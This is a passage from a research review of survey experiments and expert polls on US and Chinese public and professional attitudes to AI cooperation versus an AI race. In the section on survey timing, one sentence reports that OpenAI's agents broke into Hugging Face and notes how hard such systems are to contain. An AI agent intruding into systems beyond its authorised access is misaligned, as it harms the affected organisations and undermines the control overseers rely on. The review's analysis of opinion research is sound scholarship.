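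| They allow mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| They pause AI development, robustly and together | 13% | 19% |
| They move most AI research into a jointly monitored international project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher among people who had read the scenario, with a combined *p*-value of 0.040. But the same 42 people answered all four questions, so a few optimists assigned by chance to the scenario group would have raised all four averages. If the combined test treated the four answers as independent, the true *p*-value is higher. With groups this small, a comparison on a single question can reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

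Even if the effect is real, it is on forecasts of cooperation. Like the forecasts in the 2018 survey, these don't measure support for cooperation. A reader might expect a near-disaster to frighten both governments into negotiating, as the Cuban missile crisis did before Washington and Moscow set up their hotline and signed a nuclear test ban. The same reader could still think an agreement with China would be a mistake.

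Two follow-up experiments in the United States did not significantly change attitudes to cooperation. In the first, 39 people answered a series of questions about whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI, and by the end, most had concluded that nobody should have it. The second used the strike scenario with 40 people.

Neither experiment had much chance of finding a rise in support for cooperation. Agreement that a joint international project would be better than a competitive race already averaged between 5.6 and 6.1 on a seven-point scale, so it could rise by at most 1.4 points. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, groups of 20 would be large enough to reliably detect only changes of about 1.3 points or more. A rise that large would require nearly everyone to give the highest possible answer. There was more room for a fall, but the experiments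 could easily have missed one of a full point. They are therefore only weak evidence that crisis scenarios don't turn people against cooperation.

High agreement with such statements may also be weak evidence of attitudes to AI in particular. Participants in both studies agreed strongly, at above 6 out of 7, that no single country should have sole control over superintelligent AI, but they might have said the same about the world's oil or oceans. None of the statements mentioned the possibility that China would break an agreement. These answers, from 79 people, do not show that public opinion is no obstacle to a treaty.

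The clearest result was that 90% of conservatives ordered the strike, compared with 20% of liberals. If half the sample read the scenario and those readers were evenly divided between the two camps, each camp had only ten people, and nine conservatives and two liberals ordered the strike. Chance would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time, but its exact size is very uncertain. The gap probably also reflects how each camp responds to a unanimous recommendation from national-security advisers.

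Conservatives and liberals did not differ detectably in their attitudes to cooperation, though a sample of 40 would reveal only a very large difference. Ordering the strike is consistent with favouring a joint project. In the scenario, China is blocking a treaty and there is no time left for one, so a person who would much have preferred an agreement might still decide to attack.

### A treaty or a race

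Fear of an AI catastrophe can lead people to support a treaty or a race, because either might seem like the way to prevent it. The articles in Johanna's experiment said that bad actors could misuse powerful AI, which is a reason to stay ahead of them, and that AI could escape control, which is a reason for everyone to stop.

A hypothetical American voter cares only about avoiding catastrophe. She thinks the risk is 10% if the United States builds superintelligent AI first and 30% if China does. In a race, she gives the United States a 75% chance of winning. A treaty would stop both countries if it held, but she thinks there is a 50% chance that China would cheat and build the AI unopposed. She therefore estimates the overall risk at 15% with either a race or a treaty, and has no preference. The table shows what happens when she believes one of three messages.

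| What she believes | Risk if America builds it | Risk if China builds it | Overall risk with a race | Overall risk with a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her original view | 10% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| AI is twice as dangerous as she thought, whoever builds it | 20% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| AI is twice as dangerous as she thought, but only in China's hands | 10% | 60% | 22.5% | 30% |
| Nobody can control it, and the risk is the same for both | 60% | 60% | 60% | 30% |

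The first message doubles her fear and leaves her as undecided as before. The second makes her want a race and the third a treaty, although all three give the same risk from Chinese AI. In general, the treaty is safer for her if

chance that the treaty holds > chance that America wins the race × (1 − *a*/*c*),

where *a* is the risk from American AI and *c* the risk from Chinese AI. Only the ratio of the two risks matters, so a warning that multiplies both by the same amount changes nothing. A message about inspections could also persuade her, by raising the chance that the treaty holds, without making her any more afraid.

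Real voters also care about what AI might do for them, and a treaty would give some of that up. When those benefits are counted, a greater danger from everyone's AI makes the treaty more attractive, because winning the race is worth less. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the related argument that governments have more room to cooperate as the perceived harm from uncontrolled AI rises. Part of its evidence is polling from 2023, in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction and about 60% supported a six-month pause. But these results cover only concern and support for a pause, and a voter whose concern came from the second message in the table would want her government to race.

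The difference between the messages might also explain why the 2018 Musk message lowered support for military AI but the Hawking message did not, though the speakers also differed.

A new experiment could test the idea by describing the same disaster, with the same probability, to two groups. One would read that no country knows how to control such a system, and the other that a careful country could control it but a reckless one could not. A third group would read neither. Half of each group, chosen at random, would also read that inspectors could reliably catch cheating. Everyone would then answer separate questions about their worry and their support for American safety rules, an agreement binding both countries, and spending to get ahead of China. To check that the messages had changed the beliefs they were meant to change, the researchers could also ask how dangerous American and Chinese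 AI would each be. They would ask this last so that it didn't influence the other answers.

*Beyond Killer Robots* suggests a related experiment to test whether strategic cues turn worry about military AI into support for it. Either experiment would need a large sample. Detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, about the size of the Musk message's effect, takes roughly 700 people per group. Testing whether the promise of inspections matters more after one message than after the other would take about four times as many people, if the two effects also differed by 0.15 standard deviations.

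## Experiments on rivalry in China, Taiwan and Britain

An AI agreement between the United States and China would need some public tolerance in both countries, but most of the experiments described so far had only American participants. A message that made Americans more willing to cooperate would achieve little if it also made Chinese people more suspicious. Researchers have also run rivalry experiments in China, Taiwan and Britain, but most were about microchips, trade or military disputes, so applying their results to AI requires some justification.

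### Paying for rivalry in Britain and Taiwan

Singer's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Public Opinion and National Security* (2024), used survey experiments to study two publics affected by the contest between the United States and China. The British experiment was about buying dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Singer found that Britons favored buying from allies over adversaries, a practice known as friendshoring.

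The Taiwanese experiment was about semiconductors. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, including those that train AI, and many Taiwanese hope that other countries' dependence on these chips deters a Chinese attack. This supposed protection is called the Silicon Shield. Singer examined how people weigh the economic costs of keeping such a chokepoint, a stage of production that other countries can't do without. People became more willing to bear these costs when faced with competition from an adversary.

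Both experiments concerned AI's inputs and related technologies, not agreements on AI. A Briton who would rather buy an American chip than a Chinese one is choosing a supplier, perhaps because she worries about spying, and could still want Britain to sign an AI treaty with China.

The Taiwanese result is closer to support for racing, because racing also requires people to pay for an advantage over a rival. It is evidence against the idea that the public will lose interest in a technological contest once it learns the cost. However, Taiwanese people may believe that losing their advantage would invite an invasion, which few Americans would expect from losing the lead in AI. Willingness to pay in Taiwan is therefore probably near the upper end of what we should expect elsewhere.

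If people in mainland China react as the Taiwanese did, American restrictions on chip exports could make them more willing to pay for a Chinese chip industry. This is a conjecture, since Singer did not survey the mainland, but critics of race talk fear this kind of reaction.

Singer's third case was Israel after it built its Iron Dome missile defences. The study there used a natural experiment, in which events rather than a researcher decide who is exposed to something. Israelis responded hawkishly to threats from Hamas even when the defences protected them from physical harm. If this holds for other threats, telling people that their power grid is safe from a Chinese AI attack might not make them much less hawkish about China.

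### When the other country gains more

People may oppose an agreement that benefits their own country if it benefits a rival more. International relations scholars call a country's own benefit its absolute gain, and they call the difference between that benefit and the rival's benefit its relative gain.

Suppose that an AI safety agreement would prevent accidents worth 10 points to the United States and 10 points to China. The United States is ahead in this example, and the agreement would cost it 6 points of its advantage. It therefore gains 4 points overall and China gains 10. A citizen who cares about relative gains might value the agreement as

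own country's gain − *w* × (rival's gain − own country's gain),

where *w* is how much the gap matters to her.

| Weight on the gap (*w*) | Value to an American | Value to a Chinese citizen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 13 |
| 1 | −2 | 16 |

The American opposes the agreement once *w* exceeds two-thirds, even though her country would still be better off with it than without it. If each country gained 7 points instead, she would support the agreement whatever the value of *w*. If both citizens cared only about the gap, one of them would oppose any agreement except an exactly equal one.

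Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022), in *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation*, tested whether people think this way about trade. They ran parallel experiments in the United States and China between December 2020 and January 2021. Some respondents read that their country's economy was declining relative to an unnamed trading partner's, and others read that it was rising. Other Americans read that their economy was declining relative to China's, and other Chinese respondents read that theirs was rising relative to America's. The researchers then measured support for a trade agreement with the partner.

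| What respondents read | Fall in American support | Fall in Chinese support |
|---|---|---|
| Own country declining, partner unnamed | 43% | 18% |
| Own country declining relative to China | 86% | Not tested |
| Own country rising relative to the United States | Not tested | 28% |

These are almost certainly relative falls, because support could drop by 86 percentage points only if nearly everyone had initially favoured the agreement. If the researchers calculated them from average answers on a scale, the percentages also depend on where the scale's zero is, as the 27% in the 2018 American experiment does. The direction of the effects is more informative than their size.

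The American results fit a concern with relative gains, but the Chinese results fit it only in part. People who had just read that China was rising relative to the United States should have been pleased with the balance of gains. Their support fell anyway, so naming the United States must have mattered for some other reason. The trade war was in its third year, and some respondents may have resented the Americans or doubted that they would keep their word. Assuring a Chinese audience that China is catching up may therefore do little to win support for an agreement with Washington.

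The 86% and the 28% don't show that Americans are more hostile, because the two groups read opposite news about their own country. Nguyen and colleagues thought it unrealistic to say that China was declining relative to the United States, so no one was told this. The results for the unnamed partner allow a fairer comparison and suggest that Americans reacted more strongly to decline, although many Americans probably pictured China as the partner.

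According to Nguyen and colleagues, people who read about decline expected their country to lose from the global order, and this expectation lowered their support for cooperation. The evidence linking the expectation to lower support is only correlational. News of decline also lowered support among Democrats, but by less than among Republicans and independents.

Telling people that their country is ahead may not make them more generous to a rival. *The Damocles Delusion* found in experiments in the United States and China that a sense of national power made people see more threat from abroad. Americans also perceived more threat when their country's power was rising than when it was declining. These experiments measured perceived threat rather than support for cooperation, so they don't contradict the findings about cooperation. But they suggest that an arms-race frame could harm it whether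 the speaker says that the country is winning or losing.

Relative gains may also work differently in AI than in trade. A trade agreement lets both economies grow, whereas many proposed AI agreements would hold both countries back. A public that cared about the gap between the countries could welcome limits that held the rival back more. If both countries stopped building more powerful AI, the leader would keep its lead, so the agreement would look better to people who thought their own country was ahead. In June 2026, Pew found that about a third of Americans thought China was ahead.

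### How each public reads the other's military moves

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, looked for signs of the security dilemma in a 2016 paired survey experiment on Americans and Chinese people. Respondents considered military disputes in the South China Sea and around Hawaii. Abbe (2026) describes the experiment in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph.

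Chinese and American respondents both gave defensive reasons for their own country's actions and offensive reasons for the other's. The pattern was stronger in China, where respondents judged American intentions far more harshly than Americans judged Chinese intentions.

A common remedy for this kind of misunderstanding is to have people imagine the other side's view. The researchers tested it by first asking some respondents to consider the other country's perceptions. Americans who did so became more willing to answer Chinese de-escalation with their own, but Chinese respondents became more inclined to escalate after the Americans had de-escalated.

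Abbe's explanation is that Chinese respondents already saw American actions as shows of resolve rather than trust, and that taking the American perspective strengthened this view. They also associated de-escalation with weakness. Imagining a rival's thoughts can calm people if they believe the rival is afraid, but not if they believe it is planning aggression.

The backfire does not seem to be limited to Chinese people. Abbe also describes an experiment in which students in China's Zhejiang province decided how much money to send to a partner. Taking the partner's perspective made them send more when the situation was cooperative and less when it was competitive. Perspective-taking seems to amplify whatever relationship people think they are in. If so, asking people to see AI from Beijing's or Washington's point of view could help after a message about shared risk and do harm after a message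 about a race.

*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports a different result from a reanalysis of existing survey and experimental data from China and the United States. It finds that perspective-taking reduced people's preference for escalation, and that nationalism consistently predicted support for hawkish policies. Both findings on perspective-taking could be true if it calms Americans more than it provokes Chinese people, because an average over both countries would then show a reduction. The separate effects matter more than the average for an agreement that needs both governments.

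The paired experiment also took place before the trade war and the pandemic, and Abbe suspects that Americans may since have become more like the Chinese respondents. The share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42% in 2024, and American opinion has softened a little since then. Abbe notes that 27% viewed China favourably in 2026, up from 14% in 2023, though 71% still viewed it unfavourably.

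Later experiments give little reason to think that the pattern has gone away. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that, according to various theories, ought to ease mutual suspicion:

- whether weapons for defence can be told apart from weapons for attack
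- how much the two economies depend on each other
- the nuclear weapons on both sides
- the fact that each country's fear feeds the other's.

None of these easily reduced the suspicion. The last is close to what critics of race talk tell the public. In *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao argues that the race narrative makes each side see even the other's precautions as offensive. Bell and Quek's result suggests that pointing this out once in a survey won't change many minds. However, most respondents already knew that both countries have nuclear weapons and trade heavily with each other, so a reminder told them little new, which limits what we can learn from the lack of an effect.

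The problem may be worse with AI than in the military disputes. China can see an American destroyer near its coast, and the United States can withdraw it. An AI system that finds flaws in American networks so that engineers can repair them could also find flaws in Chinese networks, and the Chinese government could not tell from the outside which it was doing.

### Calling a step back a victory

One Chinese experiment, run during the trade war, tested descriptions that make it easier for a government to back down. The researchers identified "win frames", which present the outcome of a dispute as a victory. According to the *Faculty members* page of the University of Hong Kong, where Quek works, these frames could make people feel that China had won and so reduce the public backlash against the Chinese government for de-escalating.

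However, when the United States used the same frames, it could undermine the Chinese government's effort to de-escalate, even if the United States was the one backing down. An American president who presented an AI agreement to voters as a victory over China could therefore make the agreement harder for the Chinese government to defend.

This is a serious complication for research on framing, because most experiments assume a single public that hears only its own leaders. A speech in Washington that raised American support for an agreement by five points might lower Chinese support by more, yet researchers who surveyed only Americans would count it as a success. Researchers could test for this by showing the same speech to people in both countries and clearly stating which country it came from.

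### Chinese students on AI and cooperation

The experiments on trade and military disputes do not show what Chinese people think about cooperation on AI. Corvino and Li's *Survey* (2024), an article for the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, reports a non-experimental poll of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. These are China's two most prestigious universities, and many of their graduates have influential careers.

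| Statement or proposal | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7% |
| Large-scale AI development should pause worldwide for at least six months | 35% | 43% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26% | 61% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% |

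Corvino and Li take the 61% as a sign that students lean towards cooperation. But someone who expected AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments did would also disagree with the statement, as would someone who thought cooperation necessary but hopeless. The true share who think cooperation necessary may also be higher, because people who tend to agree with any survey statement would have been counted against it.

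Students who see a need for cooperation don't seem to be motivated by fear of extinction. At least 43% of the sample must have thought that AI would not be safe without cooperation but did not say that it could threaten humanity. They may have been thinking of other risks they ranked, such as misinformation and political tension. A much smaller share of these students than of Americans believe that AI could be catastrophic, so a campaign for an agreement that relied on warnings of catastrophe would have more minds to change. But the low level of belief may also mean that the students have heard such warnings and were not convinced.

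Support for cooperation was also weaker on a specific proposal. More students opposed a worldwide six-month pause than supported it, whereas a majority supported one in American polls from 2023. The students may have thought a pause would leave China behind, or they may just have liked what AI could do for them.

Students at two Beijing universities don't represent the Chinese public as a whole. *Sovereignty, Security, & U.S.-China Relations* (Zeller, Sexton and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader survey of Chinese public opinion, though not about AI. People tended to view the United States unfavourably, but most thought that peaceful and friendly relations with it were important for China's economic development. A majority also supported alliances, above all with Russia, that would make better relations with the United States difficult. As in the United States, many people in China seem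 to hold views that support both rivalry and cooperation.

### Whether Chinese respondents can answer freely

People who live under censorship may give the answer they think the government wants. Corvino and Li promised anonymity, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid up to 20 yuan (about $2.80). WeChat, China's main messaging app, ties accounts to real identities. The researchers admit that their questions about regulation and about cooperation with the United States were political, and that the popular answers to both matched the government's position.

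This doesn't prove that students were hiding their opinions, since Americans also strongly support regulating AI and have no need to please Beijing. The students' ranking of AI risks suggests some candour. More of them put surveillance and loss of privacy first than any other risk, even though their government uses AI for surveillance on a vast scale. But the question didn't mention the government, and students could have been thinking of advertisers.

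This kind of caution distorts measures of support for a policy more than it distorts experimental results. If 30% of respondents always give the official answer, a poll on a policy that the government favours could overstate support by up to 30 points. In an experiment, these respondents would be spread roughly equally across the groups, so they would not create a false effect, but they would shrink a real one, for example from 10 points to 7.

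So comparisons between countries need more care than comparisons within one. In the experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, Chinese respondents supported autonomous weapons more than others did, which might partly reflect a reluctance to criticise the army. This doubt applies less to the finding that information about errors had a similar effect in all four countries. Likewise, Chinese respondents' harsh view of American intentions in the security-dilemma experiment matches what state media tell people, but the effect of perspective-taking comes from comparing Chinese respondents with each other.

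Even a randomised experiment can mislead if the message changes how cautiously people answer. A message that sounds like a government statement may remind respondents of the official line, which they may then repeat without believing it. Asking Chinese respondents to imagine the American point of view could also make some of them nervous, and they might choose the tougher response to show loyalty. The backfire would then be partly due to caution rather than hostility.

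A list experiment can reduce this problem. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as that China should accept American inspectors in its data centres. Respondents say only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which respondents do.

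The privacy makes the estimate much less precise. With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a direct question to all 1,000. To measure whether a frame changed the hidden opinion, researchers would have to run separate list experiments on people who had read the frame and people who had not. With 1,000 people in each sample, the margin of error on the frame's effect would be about 18 points, far larger than the effect of almost any message in the American experiments.

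## What foreign-policy and national-security professionals say

Officials and their advisers have usually thought about China far longer than ordinary survey respondents, and what they say about it can affect their careers. Recent surveys have recorded their opinions about AI but have not tested what might change those opinions. Two randomised experiments come closer to testing that, but they are about China, not AI.

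### Practitioners on AI risk and rivalry

Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 national-security practitioners and experts. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, report that 87% worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals, National Security Council staff, academics and technical experts. The published results don't separate current decision-makers from former ones or from people who never held such a role. The researchers didn't randomise any part of the survey, including the order of the answer options.

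According to the Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of national-security experts thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the most they would tolerate for the sake of AI leadership. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave definite answers about both the risk and their limit, or about 34 of the 111 experts. About 25 of these 34 put the risk in a higher range than their limit. The other nine chose the same range for both, so their estimates could be slightly above or below their limits. Almost a quarter of those asked for a limit said they were too uncertain to give one.

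"Catastrophe" here meant AI causing more than 10 million deaths before 2050. Those deaths could result from losing control of AI, but also from a terrorist using AI to design a virus. In a separate question, respondents estimated the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

IST asked for the highest risk of catastrophe that society should accept in exchange for the prosperity and strategic advantage of leading in AI. The answers don't show who would give up the lead, because the risk estimate covers AI from every country, and some of that risk would remain if the United States fell behind. For example, someone might put the risk at 6%, accept no more than 2%, and think it would rise to 8% if China led. Racing would still look safer to her, even though the risk is above her limit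 either way.

Other questions were closer to policy.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How will AI affect the risk of escalation between the United States and China? | Increase it 54%, reduce it 7%, unsure 27%, other 12% |
| Should the United States pursue arms-control agreements on AI-enabled weapons? | Yes 61%, no 10%, unsure 17%, other 13% |
| What should the balance be between the speed of AI development and safety? | Towards speed 29%, balanced 38%, towards safety 32% |

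In a foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that the experts' preferred balance is "already tilted toward caution". But the gap is three points, or three or four people. The tilt is clearer among people with firm views, as 12% strongly prioritised safety and only 2% strongly prioritised speed.

Support for arms control was much broader, and most of those who answered "other" also supported it with conditions. Some doubted that anyone could design or enforce such agreements. The question, as reported, didn't mention China, so the results don't show how many would support an agreement that depended on Chinese compliance.

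Respondents also rated several ways of reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Testing and evaluating models ranked first, and international coordination ranked last, with 44% confident that it would be effective. That question covered more than weapons, so the 44% isn't directly comparable with support for a weapons agreement. But the pattern suggests that many of these professionals support an agreement without being confident that it would work. Evidence that inspectors could catch cheating might increase their support for cooperation more than another warning about catastrophe would.

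The survey's ranking of diplomatic concerns deserves little weight because one result looks wrong. More than a third of the roughly 100 respondents gave the top concern, the lack of international norms for military AI, the maximum score of five, and nobody gave a five to any other risk on the list. That is hard to believe unless the answer options differed or somebody made a coding error.

The same practitioners wanted the armed forces to use AI. Only 2% saw no significant opportunity for it to make the military more effective, and 59% named slow response as one of the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats. Yet 96% wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70% proposed a red line against AI starting military actions that could trigger escalation between states. These positions are compatible, since an officer can want better AI for cyber defence and also want every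 country to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions.

In written comments, some respondents stressed winning the competition, while others would move resources to arms control even if it meant losing some capability. The 42 people who chose to answer an extra section on nuclear weapons leaned towards cooperation. Of these, 72% were at least moderately concerned about an arms race in AI for nuclear command systems, and 72% backed confidence-building measures, steps that rivals take to reassure each other. These volunteers may worry about nuclear weapons more than their colleagues do.

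### Recruitment and timing

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which supported the work, had published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that, at the launch, FLI's head of AI and national security urged detailed talks with China. This doesn't mean that the answers are false, but people who worry about AI had more reason than others to be in IST's networks and to spend up to 50 minutes on the questions.

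Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may overrepresent people who consider AI an important policy issue, and 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Shanahan and Reiner write in the foreword that the sample size was meant to keep the audience from being overly biased in either direction. A larger sample reduces chance error, but recruiting 1,000 people in the same way would probably have left the bias about the same. It is also unclear whether the bias raises or lowers measured support for rivalry, because some people who consider AI important want to slow it down and others want America to win.

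The survey opened soon after the news of Claude Mythos, a powerful AI model from Anthropic, and closed just before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. If practitioners had been asked in September, after the break-in became public, they might have been more worried about losing control of AI. Their views on China could have moved either way, since the break-in showed both how useful such systems would be to an attacker and how hard they are to contain. The published results combine early and late answers.

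### What members of the Council on Foreign Relations expect

Over nearly the same weeks, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another American think tank, asked its members and those of partner institutes abroad to predict how AI would affect the world by 2035. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, is based on 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. They report no random assignment. Of the roughly 230 respondents who answered questions about themselves, 12% worked in national government, a third worked in the private sector outside AI, and 41% were 65 or older. Few were decision-makers, although many probably know some.

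More than 80% of respondents expected AI rules to be closer to fragmented than coherent in 2035. Respondents most often named a bilateral deal between the United States and China as the most likely trigger for a binding multilateral agreement, and 53% thought that a conflict between the two would fragment AI governance further. Like the forecasts of cooperation in the 2018 American survey, these answers measure expectations rather than preferences, so even people who support cooperation may have predicted fragmentation.

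Over 70% of respondents thought that a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. The shared-risk frame is meant to have a similar effect, but it only warns of an accident, and a warning is much easier to ignore. The respondents could also be wrong, because each government might blame the other for the accident or decide that it needed better AI to defend itself.

### Giving a name with an opinion on China

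Professionals may not express the views they hold. In *Under Pressure*, a draft study, Cerny and Truex (2024) tested whether American foreign-policy professionals sound more hostile to China when someone knows who they are. They emailed 7,841 people at 102 think tanks and other organisations between August and October 2023, and 495 (6.3%) completed the survey. Two-thirds of respondents worked for think tanks or nonprofits. Only 3% worked for the government at the time, though 43% had some government experience. The respondents were mostly experts and advisers, and the survey covered China policy in general.

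The researchers randomly told some people that their answers were anonymous. They told the others that researchers at Princeton University and the Carter Center could see their answers, and asked them to type in their names. Everyone answered the same questions about China. Unlike a framing experiment, which varies the message, this one varied who people were told could see their answers.

Overall, people who gave their names were not clearly more hawkish. The possible exception was whether they called China an enemy, where the named group scored 0.27 points higher. The draft gives a 95% confidence interval (the range of plausible effects) from −0.036 to 0.500, which includes zero. The minus sign may be a misprint, because without it the interval would be centred on the estimate, as such intervals normally are. If so, the result would be statistically significant, but as one of several outcomes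 it would hardly change the overall picture.

The anonymous group had 273 people and the named group had 222. With groups of that size, the researchers could reliably detect an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so they may have missed a smaller one. The manipulation was also mild, because an adviser may care much less about a Princeton professor knowing her opinion of China than about her next employer knowing it.

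The groups differ in size partly because more people quit after being asked for their name, especially people with favourable views of China. Cerny and Truex argue that this should have pushed their estimates towards zero, presumably because those who left were the most sensitive to exposure. But losing them also made the named group more hawkish on average, even if nobody changed an answer. Cerny and Truex checked their results with statistical adjustments, which can only partly make up for the missing people.

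### Who feels pressure to sound hawkish

Cerny and Truex asked respondents whether they or their colleagues had ever experienced social pressure to express certain views on China policy, and 108 of the 495 (22%) said yes. The abstract rounds this up to roughly one in four. The question didn't specify the direction of the pressure, but 60 of the 75 people who described an example said it was to be more hawkish or critical. Among the quarter of respondents with the least confrontational views, 34% reported pressure, compared with 16% of the quarter with the most confrontational views.

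Among these 108 people, those who gave a name answered more hawkishly. They were more likely to call China an enemy, to want rapid action to contain it and to want American forces to defend Taiwan. The differences were large, at around a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale.

This finding is less secure than the experiment's main result. Cerny and Truex call it exploratory because they hadn't planned the comparison in advance. With about 54 people in each group, only effects above half a standard deviation are easy to detect, so the significant estimates are probably too large. People answered the question about pressure after being asked for their names, which may have affected who said yes. If it did, random assignment no longer ensures that the named and anonymous people in this subgroup are comparable.

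The researchers had predicted that junior professionals would react most to giving their names, but the experiment didn't show this. Senior professionals who gave their names reported colder feelings towards China. But the researchers examined 14 subgroups on three outcomes, so we would expect about two significant results by chance.

The 55 interviews show in more detail how the pressure works. Some people described direct censorship, such as a boss who blocked an article for criticising current policy, but this was unusual. More often, interviewees had noticed who was getting ahead, and one called the result "hawkflation". A young woman said she felt pressure to overcompensate by being more hawkish, and several people said that anyone hoping to serve in government had to be more careful. Others rejected the idea of groupthink and pointed to fierce arguments between the parties over Taiwan.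 Cerny and Truex, who are both Democrats and have publicly taken less confrontational positions on China, note that this may have affected whom they could reach.

### How private support could disappear from policy

The views people gave anonymously were fairly moderate, perhaps more so than an official who heard only public debate would guess. After weighting for the shortage of Republicans, 78% of the anonymous group wanted the United States to cooperate with China on issues of shared concern. Only 34% agreed that it must take rapid action to contain China, while 43% disagreed.

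Suppose that 20 advisers meet to discuss an AI safety agreement with China. Privately, 12 favour it and eight oppose it. If five of the supporters speak against it to protect their careers, the official in charge hears 13 objections and seven endorsements, and reasonably concludes that most of her advisers oppose it. The seven who spoke in favour also think they are outnumbered, so fewer may speak up next time. In *Under Pressure*, their summary of the study for China Focus, Cerny and Truex suggest that something like this leads professionals to overestimate their colleagues' support for confrontation. They didn't measure those estimates, but a survey could do so by asking people for their own views and then for their guess at their colleagues' average view.

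The interviewees more often described a subtler habit, which Cerny and Truex call discourse mirroring. An adviser keeps her recommendation but presents it in terms of a threat so that people will listen. For example, someone who wanted joint safety tests with Chinese laboratories might describe them as a way to monitor a rival. The proposal may survive, but presenting it this way repeats the arms-race frame to everyone in the meeting.

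This makes it harder to test how arms-race language affects professionals. The language might change what they dare to say, or how they say it, and so affect policy without changing their private opinions. An experiment with anonymous answers would miss that effect. To find it, researchers could randomly vary both the description of AI and whether people give their names, then check whether the arms-race frame has a larger effect on those who do. With 495 people, they could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more, which is larger than the effect most messages have even on the public.

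Pressure may also have affected answers to the IST survey. Responses were confidential, but the researchers knew who some respondents were because 16 people answered in interviews. If respondents worried about seeming soft on China, private support for arms control could be above 61%. But they also knew the institute was concerned about AI risk, which might have made them sound more cautious about AI than they were.

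### Which Chinese signals reassure experts

Lasting cooperation also depends on how professionals interpret what China says and does. In December 2022, Lin and Ralston surveyed 1,931 members of the American public and 1,270 foreign-policy experts for *The Elusive Consensus* (2026). The experts included about 255 policymakers who had held fairly senior posts in the George W. Bush, Obama or first Trump administration. The rest were think-tank researchers and academics.

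The policymakers rated the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad, as more threatening to American interests than any other group did, by 0.82 to 1.07 points on a scale from 0 to 6. This comparison was not randomised, so the gap could have several causes. Policymakers may have seen more of the programme's military side, or government may attract people who are quick to see threats. Some members of the public had probably never heard of the programme and chose a number near the middle. Republican policymakers rated the threat 1.05 points higher than Democratic policymakers did, while the party gap among the public was 0.28 points in the same direction.

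Lin and Ralston then ran an experiment. Everyone read that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called concerns about the programme in Africa overstated. The comparison group was given no reason, and everyone else was given one of three reasons.

| Wang's reason | Main reported effect on perceived threat |
|---|---|
| China is waiving and restructuring African countries' debts | Think-tank researchers felt less threatened, by 0.50 points |
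| The programme benefits everyone, including the United States if it takes part | Republican, security and East Asia experts felt less threatened, by about 0.5 points |
| The United States invests in Africa too, so criticism of China is hypocritical | Policymakers and the public felt more threatened, by about 0.23 points |

None of the three reasons measurably reassured the policymakers, but the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. If the researchers divided the policymakers evenly, only about 64 read each version, and an experiment of that size would often miss an effect smaller than half a standard deviation. The small groups also make it doubtful that the appeal to fairness backfired with policymakers. In groups of 64, a difference of 0.23 points would normally be significant only if answers had a standard deviation below 0.7, which is implausibly narrow on this scale.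 The same difference among the public is much more credible because nearly 500 people read each version.

The finding that debt relief reassured think-tank researchers also comes from small groups, of about 58 each. If the effect is real, it suggests that experts respond when China gives something up. The nearest equivalent in AI might be letting foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre, which would require Beijing to give up some secrecy. An appeal to fairness, such as a complaint that America denies China the chips that America itself uses, might annoy the people it was meant to persuade. Both are guesses, because AI, unlike a port in Africa, might escape human control, and because debt relief is easier to verify than restraint in a laboratory.

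Republican and Democratic policymakers are divided over the threat. Talk of a consensus on China may therefore partly reflect what people feel able to say in public, given the pressure that Cerny and Truex describe.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Few elected politicians appear in any of these samples. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. They made policy decisions, but not about relations with China. Baobao Zhang, who also ran the 2018 American experiment, was one of the researchers.

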